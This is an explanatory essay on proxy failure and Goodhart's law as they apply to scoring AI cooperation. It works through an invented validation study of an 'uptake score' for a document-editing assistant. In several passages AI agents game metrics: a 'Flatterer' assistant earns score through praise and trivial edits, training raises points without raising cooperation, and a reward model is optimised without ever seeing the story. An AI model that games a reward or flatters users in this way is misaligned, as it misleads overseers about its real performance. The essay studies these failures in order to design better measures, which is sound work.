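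In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) see the same pattern in schools, markets, brains and evolution, and call it proxy failure. Higgins and colleagues applied this idea to evidence of validity. In the theory of proxy failure, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the rat catchers. When a developer trains a kitchen program, the developer is the regulator and the agents are the strategies the program could adopt.

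John and colleagues think regulators can rarely avoid using a proxy, because they often can't observe the goal directly, they can't foresee every consequence of what they reward, and they have to rank the options, which usually means reducing each one to a single number.

A proxy comes under pressure to fail when something depends on it and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. The two Overcooked kitchens differ on the second condition, since a program can earn points by itself only in Counter Circuit. The theory therefore predicts that training on points will weaken the link between points and cooperation more in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination.

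A measure can be gamed without anyone intending to cheat. Peacocks don't plan to deceive peahens, but if showy feathers win mates, evolution will favour any way of growing them that takes little energy. Training will similarly favour whatever behaviour raises the reward most easily.

A measure that becomes a target often still tracks its goal to some extent. Some signals are physically tied to the goal and hard to fake. In other cases, the regulator is under pressure, for example from customers who will leave if the product gets worse. OpenAI reversed its update quickly, but an institution with no competitors and no complaints might have kept a bad measure for years.

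This flexibility makes the theory hard to test, because a researcher can always explain the result after the fact, attributing a proxy's failure to too much pressure or its success to some constraint. To make a prediction, the researcher would have to say in advance which constraints are strong enough to keep the proxy from failing. John and colleagues admit that one of their central ideas, that proxies are more likely to fail in more complex systems, still needs rigorous testing.

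### Was it ever the right measure?

In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Dan Davies thinks people blame Goodhart's law for a simpler mistake. He argues that Strathern's wording can't be right, because the number of smallpox cases doesn't stop being a good measure of smallpox when a vaccination programme aims to reduce it. Goodhart advised on the 1989 law that introduced inflation targets in New Zealand, so he can hardly have objected to targets in general.

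Davies reads the law as applying only to statistical regularities, where someone controls one thing because it has tended to accompany another. If teachers "teach to the test" and pupils learn nothing useful, he would say the school was "not testing the right thing".

This objection fits some of the evidence very well. A reward model that never sees the story can't measure whether an answer about the story is correct, so it was a poor measure even before it became a training target. The same may be true of points in Counter Circuit, which one cook could always earn alone.

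These two failures need different remedies. If a measure was never valid, the developer should replace it, because reducing the pressure on it won't help. If it was valid until somebody optimised it, it may still work well where nothing depends on the score. For example, a count of passed onions could remain a good measure of cooperation among players who don't know about the count.

Davies's solution is to specify the output you want and the resources available, then leave people alone to produce it. An employer who only wants soup has no reason to care who carried the onions, and can use this approach because points measure soup directly.

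A developer who wants cooperation can't use this solution, because nobody can count cooperation directly. One of Davies's readers says that even smallpox is measured indirectly, since officials count reported cases and can lower that number by testing less. That seems right, but reported cases still track smallpox much more closely than any measure researchers have proposed tracks cooperation.

### Why optimise an imperfect measure at all?

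Developers who refuse to optimise an imperfect measure of cooperation usually optimise something else instead. The agents that Biswas and colleagues tested had trained mainly on points, and they left most of the openings people gave them unused in Counter Circuit. A reward that gives an agent no credit for noticing its partner is a flawed target too, as is a bonus for constructive interdependence.

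Imperfect targets can also work. The reward model in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment was trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers, which are an imperfect guide to truth. Training on it still raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. Once the models had the information they needed, people's approval was linked closely enough to correctness that the models could learn to win it by answering correctly.

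The result depends on how far the developer optimizes the measure. In the robot example, cutting idle time from 40% to 20% raises the quality score from 3.75 to 9.75, but cutting it to zero lowers the score to 7.75. A developer who stopped at the edge of the data would get nearly all of the possible improvement without knowing the true formula. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about causal effects, where a moderate intervention can achieve more than an extreme one.

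The developer can also limit how much any one measure counts. If hand-overs earn only a small bonus on top of the task reward, an agent gains little from needless ones, but it may ignore a bonus that is too small. For managers who can't avoid indirect measures, Davies suggests using several that overlap, replacing them regularly, and treating a surprising score as a reason to investigate rather than to reward or punish anyone. For example, if one agent's count jumps to 60 hand-overs, somebody should watch the game before deciding whether to promote the agent.

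## How can a measure be checked before anyone relies on it?

It is safer to check a measure before anything depends on it, because a developer who waits for a surprising score may find a flaw in the measure only after releasing the agent. In the invented example below, a software company makes an assistant that edits shared documents alongside people. One of its teams wants to score how well the assistant cooperates so that it can decide which version to release.

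The team proposes an uptake score. People who write with a partner leave openings, such as a comment, a half-finished sentence or a correction to the partner's text. The score is the share of these openings that the assistant acts on with an edit the person keeps. If a person leaves 50 openings and keeps the assistant's edits for 24 of them, the score is 48%.

Many developers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, publish them without this kind of check. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Slightly under half had no reported evidence or argument for their construct validity.

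### Write down the claim

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out argument-based validation. Researchers first state what they want to conclude from a score and how they will use it. They then list the assumptions behind that conclusion and use, and look for evidence on each. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach to machine learning benchmarks.

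The team writes: "When people write short reports with our assistant, versions with higher uptake scores are better partners in the joint-activity sense, so we should release the version with the highest score." *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains the four inferences that Kane finds in claims like this.

| Inference | What the team assumes | What would count against it |
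|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The software recognises openings and the edits that respond to them | People who label the same sessions by hand get different results |
| Generalisation | A few sessions show how the assistant behaves across short reports | The score changes greatly from one report to the next |
| Extrapolation | A high score in the test reflects cooperation in ordinary work | High-scoring versions ignore a change of plan |
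| Decision | Choosing versions by their score gives people better partners | Scores rise and nothing else improves |

Strong evidence for one inference can't make up for weak evidence for another. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) quotes Kane's comparison with a chain, which is "only as strong as its weakest link".

The decision also affects how much evidence the team needs. Cook and Hatala discuss a checklist for scoring trainees as they practise lumbar puncture on a model. In this procedure, a doctor takes fluid from a patient's spine with a needle. Cook and Hatala judge the evidence good enough for deciding whether a trainee may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not for certifying a neurologist to do it alone. Similarly, the uptake score might be good enough to choose versions for further testing before it is good enough to choose one for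 release.

### List what else could produce a high score

An assistant could score well because its writing is so good that people keep whatever it produces, or because its changes are too small for anyone to bother deleting. Some people may also leave it easier tasks than others, such as "fix this typo".

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) recommends pre-gaming, in which designers, before adopting a metric, imagine how someone could exploit it. For example, one team member could spend an afternoon trying to design an assistant that gets a high uptake score without cooperating.

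Manheim warns against closing every loophole with a rule about how to do the work. If a school measures hours in the classroom, teachers may neglect lesson planning. If the school then requires fixed hours of planning, teachers can no longer choose what would help their pupils most.

More data of the same kind may not rule out the other explanations. Reynolds points out that success on a set of legal questions may reflect general legal reasoning or just familiarity with that type of question, and more questions of that type may not distinguish the two. To tell whether a measure tracks cooperation or writing ability, the team needs to test it on partners that are good at one and poor at the other.

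### Test partners known to differ

The team builds four assistants and has 30 people each work with all four in random order, without telling them which is which. The Collaborator writes well and responds to the person. The Beginner responds just as readily but writes badly. The Soloist writes very well but ignores the person. The Flatterer praises every comment and makes a tiny change next to it. Editors who don't know which assistant was involved grade the finished reports, and the participants fill in Attig and colleagues' Perceived Cooperativity Scale.

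| Invented results | Report quality, out of 100 | Uptake score | Questionnaire, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborator | 82 | 71% | 4.8 |
| Beginner | 58 | 64% | 3.9 |
| Soloist | 83 | 18% | 4.4 |
| Flatterer | 57 | 52% | 4.6 |

The Soloist gets the best grades without cooperating, and the uptake score correctly ranks it last. The questionnaire ranks it above the Beginner, so people's ratings seem to depend partly on the quality of the writing.

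The Flatterer's 52% shows that the rule has a loophole, so the team now counts an opening only if the person doesn't have to raise the same point again. Because it chose this new rule after seeing how these four assistants behaved, the team tests it with new people and new reports. In the second test, the Collaborator scores 66%, the Beginner 57%, the Flatterer 21% and the Soloist 15%.

The team would have learned much less if it had only compared the Collaborator with a bad writer that ignored people. Cook and Hatala give the example of a test that is meant to measure suturing but measures sterile technique instead. Senior doctors would still outscore students, because they are better at both. Finding an expected difference between groups is therefore weak evidence for a measure, although failing to find one is strong evidence against it. Cook and Hatala reviewed 417 studies of medical simulation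 tests. Of these, 306 compared experts with novices, and 138 of those 306 reported no other evidence of validity.

### Measure cooperation in two unlike ways

Next, the team compares the uptake score with the questionnaire in a larger study. The two methods have little in common, as the traits-by-methods table requires. Each person works with an assistant, and the team randomly sets how often it checks for comments, how readily it changes its plans, and how well it writes. This produces a wide range of assistants and keeps skill separate from cooperation.

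Everyone writes two reports and fills in the questionnaire after each. The uptake scores for the two reports correlate at 0.48, so their average has a reliability of 2 × 0.48 / (1 + 0.48), or 0.65. The questionnaire scores correlate at 0.70, so their average has a reliability of 0.82.

The team should report these figures even if the questionnaire's alpha is higher, because alpha doesn't measure whether ratings are stable from one report to the next. Cook and Hatala warn against reporting the kind of reliability that is easiest to calculate instead of the kind that matters most.

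### Choose the number of people

The team wants to show that the uptake score correlates with the questionnaire and is only weakly related to how well the assistant writes alone. Testing these two claims requires different sample sizes.

If the true correlation between the uptake score and the questionnaire is 0.40, the attenuation formula gives an expected correlation of about 0.29 with these reliabilities. The team therefore plans to detect a correlation of 0.30. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, it needs:

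n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / 0.3095)² + 3 ≈ 85 people

Using 1.960 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.842 gives the 80% chance of detection. The 0.3095 is the correlation of 0.30 after Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the random error in a correlation depends almost entirely on the number of people.

The team can't use a non-significant correlation to show that the score has little to do with writing skill. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, point out that the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect an effect. No test can show that a correlation is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter.

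*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a version called two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that would matter. The team decides that it can tolerate a correlation between −0.20 and +0.20, because skill would then account for at most 4% of the variance in the scores. It then tests whether the data rule out a true correlation of +0.20 or more, and separately whether they rule out one of −0.20 or less. If the data rule out both, the team can treat the correlation as lying between the two limits. The procedure is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between them.

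For an 80% chance of passing both tests when the true correlation is zero, the team needs:

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) / 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 212 people

The 1.645 gives each one-sided test a 5% false-alarm rate. The study can fail at either limit, so the 1.282 allows a 10% chance of failure at each. The 0.2027 is 0.20 after Fisher's transformation.

| People | Observed correlation | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ±0.20? |
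|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.23 | No | No |
| 212 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No | Yes |
| 212 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |

A correlation of 0.05 in a sample of 85 people is too uncertain to show whether two measures are related. With 1,000 people, even a correlation that is clearly different from zero can be too small to matter.

The sample size depends heavily on the limits, so the team has to choose and justify them before it sees the data. Limits of ±0.10 would require about 854 people. In medicine, the justification can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where researchers treat 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale as the smallest difference that matters, because patients who improve by that much say they feel slightly better.

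The figure of 212 is also based on a true correlation of exactly zero. If the true correlation were 0.10, the team would need about 593 people for the same chance of success. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports that the usual test for correlations has an error rate different from its stated one when the sample and the limits are both small.

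Noise makes this test easier to pass, so the team should accept the result only if the uptake score also correlates with something it ought to correlate with.

The team recruits 212 people. The uptake score correlates at 0.31 with the questionnaire and at 0.04 (90% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15) with the assistant's writing skill. Both results support the claim.

### Keep one measure out of training

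The team also prepares a test that it will never use to train an assistant or choose between versions. Halfway through the second report, the person tells the assistant that the report is now for the company's board instead of its engineers. The team plans this change in advance, much as an organisation can plant errors to test a supervisor. Judges who don't know which version of the assistant they are assessing then record what share of its later edits suit the board.

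This redirection test covers only part of cooperation, but it is useful because nobody has tried to raise the scores. If the team looks at the results every week and drops the versions that do badly, it is selecting for high scores and loses that advantage.

Manheim notes that people can't game a metric they don't know about, but that they tend to work it out as they see what earns rewards. Secret metrics therefore work best if designers use them once and then change them, as schools do with exam questions. The team could write a new change of plan for each round of testing.

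### Repeat the check after training

The team now trains the assistant to raise its uptake score, then repeats the study with 212 new people, again drawing the settings at random. The earlier correlations may no longer hold, because they came from versions not trained on the score.

The next table shows three invented sets of results. The middle column combines the results so far with one possible outcome of the repeat study.

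| | Score still works after training | Score works only before training | Score never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soloist's uptake score | 15% | 15% | 63% |
| Correlation with questionnaire, before training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with writing skill, before training | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Correlation with redirection test, before training | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Correlation with redirection test, after training | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
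| Rise in average uptake score | 22 points | 25 points | 24 points |
| Rise in average redirection score | 14 points | 1 point | 1 point |

If the results match the left-hand column, the team can say that versions with higher uptake scores tend to be better partners for short reports, and that training on the score improved at least one part of cooperation that the score did not directly reward. The team can use the score to choose a version, but it has no evidence yet that the score works for novels or legal contracts.

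The middle column lets the team say that the uptake score was informative about versions nobody had trained on it, but the team can't present the 25-point rise as an improvement in cooperation. The fall in the correlation from 0.46 to 0.08 isn't conclusive by itself, because training might have made all the versions so good that they barely differed. But then the average redirection score should have risen too, and it hardly moved. The team could still use the uptake score to study assistants that other companies built without knowing about the score.

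The results in the right-hand column support only the claim that people keep well-written text and like assistants that produce it. A team with these results needs a new measure. If it had checked only the correlation with the questionnaire, it would have been satisfied with the existing one, because that correlation, 0.33, is slightly higher than in the other columns.

### How far does the claim reach?

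Suppose the results match the left-hand column, and the company's sales department wants to tell law firms that the assistant will improve their contracts. Another study may have found that lawyers who cooperate closely with a colleague write better contracts. Reynolds's main argument is that two sound studies don't automatically support a sound conclusion when combined. The findings of the first have to match the starting point of the second, including the system, the people, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Here they don't match, because the first study is about an assistant and short reports, while the second is about human colleagues and contracts.

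Reynolds describes vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up information) because of how they had built the tools. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

An average can also hide differences that matter to the next user. An uptake score of 60% might combine 90% for comments about spelling with 10% for comments about the structure of an argument, and a law firm would care much more about the comments on structure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for individual test items so others can examine what a score means. The team could release the result for each opening, with private text removed.

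### When several measures share a flaw

Manheim recommends using several measures when no single one tracks the goal closely enough. For example, schools judged only on reading and arithmetic have a reason to neglect art and science, and even a rough measure of those subjects reduces the pressure to drop them.

How much extra measures help depends on why they agree. Suppose the team averages four measures, each of which correlates at 0.50 with true cooperation. If cooperation is the only thing they have in common, they will correlate with one another at 0.25. If they also share a flaw, for example because they all reward good writing, they might correlate at 0.70. The combined score's correlation with cooperation is:

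r = 4 × 0.50 / √(4 + 12 × correlation between measures)

| | Only cooperation in common | A shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two measures | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Cronbach's alpha for the four | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Combined score's correlation with cooperation | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The measures with the shared flaw agree much more closely, and their alpha looks excellent, but combining them is barely better than using one. A team that chose measures by how well they agreed would therefore choose the worse set.

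Training can also raise several measures together without improving cooperation. If people who feel flattered give higher ratings and delete fewer of the assistant's edits, rewarding both the ratings and the number of edits kept rewards flattery twice. Manheim similarly argues that testing more subjects in schools doesn't help if pupils cheat on all the tests, and that it takes up more class time.

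If the team reports the measures separately, it can see that ratings and uptake rose while the redirection score stayed flat. Combining them into one number makes this harder to spot.

### The price of a measure that is hard to game

The team could make its score harder to game by keeping the formula secret, changing the weights at random or choosing the measures after the assistant has done its work. Manheim warns that all three can make a metric seem unfair, and that random weights can also make it harder to follow. The assistant's developers may complain if their bonuses depend on the score.

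Such a score is also harder to learn from. Suppose the team draws three of its ten tests at random each month, and the average falls from 61 to 54. The assistant may have got worse, or this month's tests may have been harder. The team could include the same test every month to tell the difference, but developers would eventually learn how to score well on it.

Manheim suggests a compromise for measures chosen after the fact. The designers announce all the possible measures in advance, and an uninvolved third party later decides which ones to drop. People then know what might count, and they have less reason to game a measure because it may be dropped if they do. They still have to wait longer for feedback, though.

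Another option is to require an uptake score of at least 55%, rather than reward ever higher scores, and choose among the versions that pass by having people use them. This removes the incentive to push the score to an extreme, though it may also remove the incentive to improve beyond 55%. Limits can also become targets. Manheim describes a concern that once airlines had to log their crews' duty hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the legal maximum as possible.

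Manheim advises designers to set a date to review each metric and to decide what would trigger an earlier review. The team might repeat its check every six months, or sooner if the uptake score rises by more than ten points or someone wants to use it for a new purpose. British schools give six-year-olds a reading test that researchers developed to find children who might struggle. It soon became a way to grade teachers and schools, a use nobody had validated.

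All this takes time, and Manheim thinks the effort should match what is at stake. A team that doesn't have time for the full check can still use the uptake score for feedback, rather than to decide which version to release. If the score shows that the assistant keeps missing comments about structure, the developers can read those comments and find out why.
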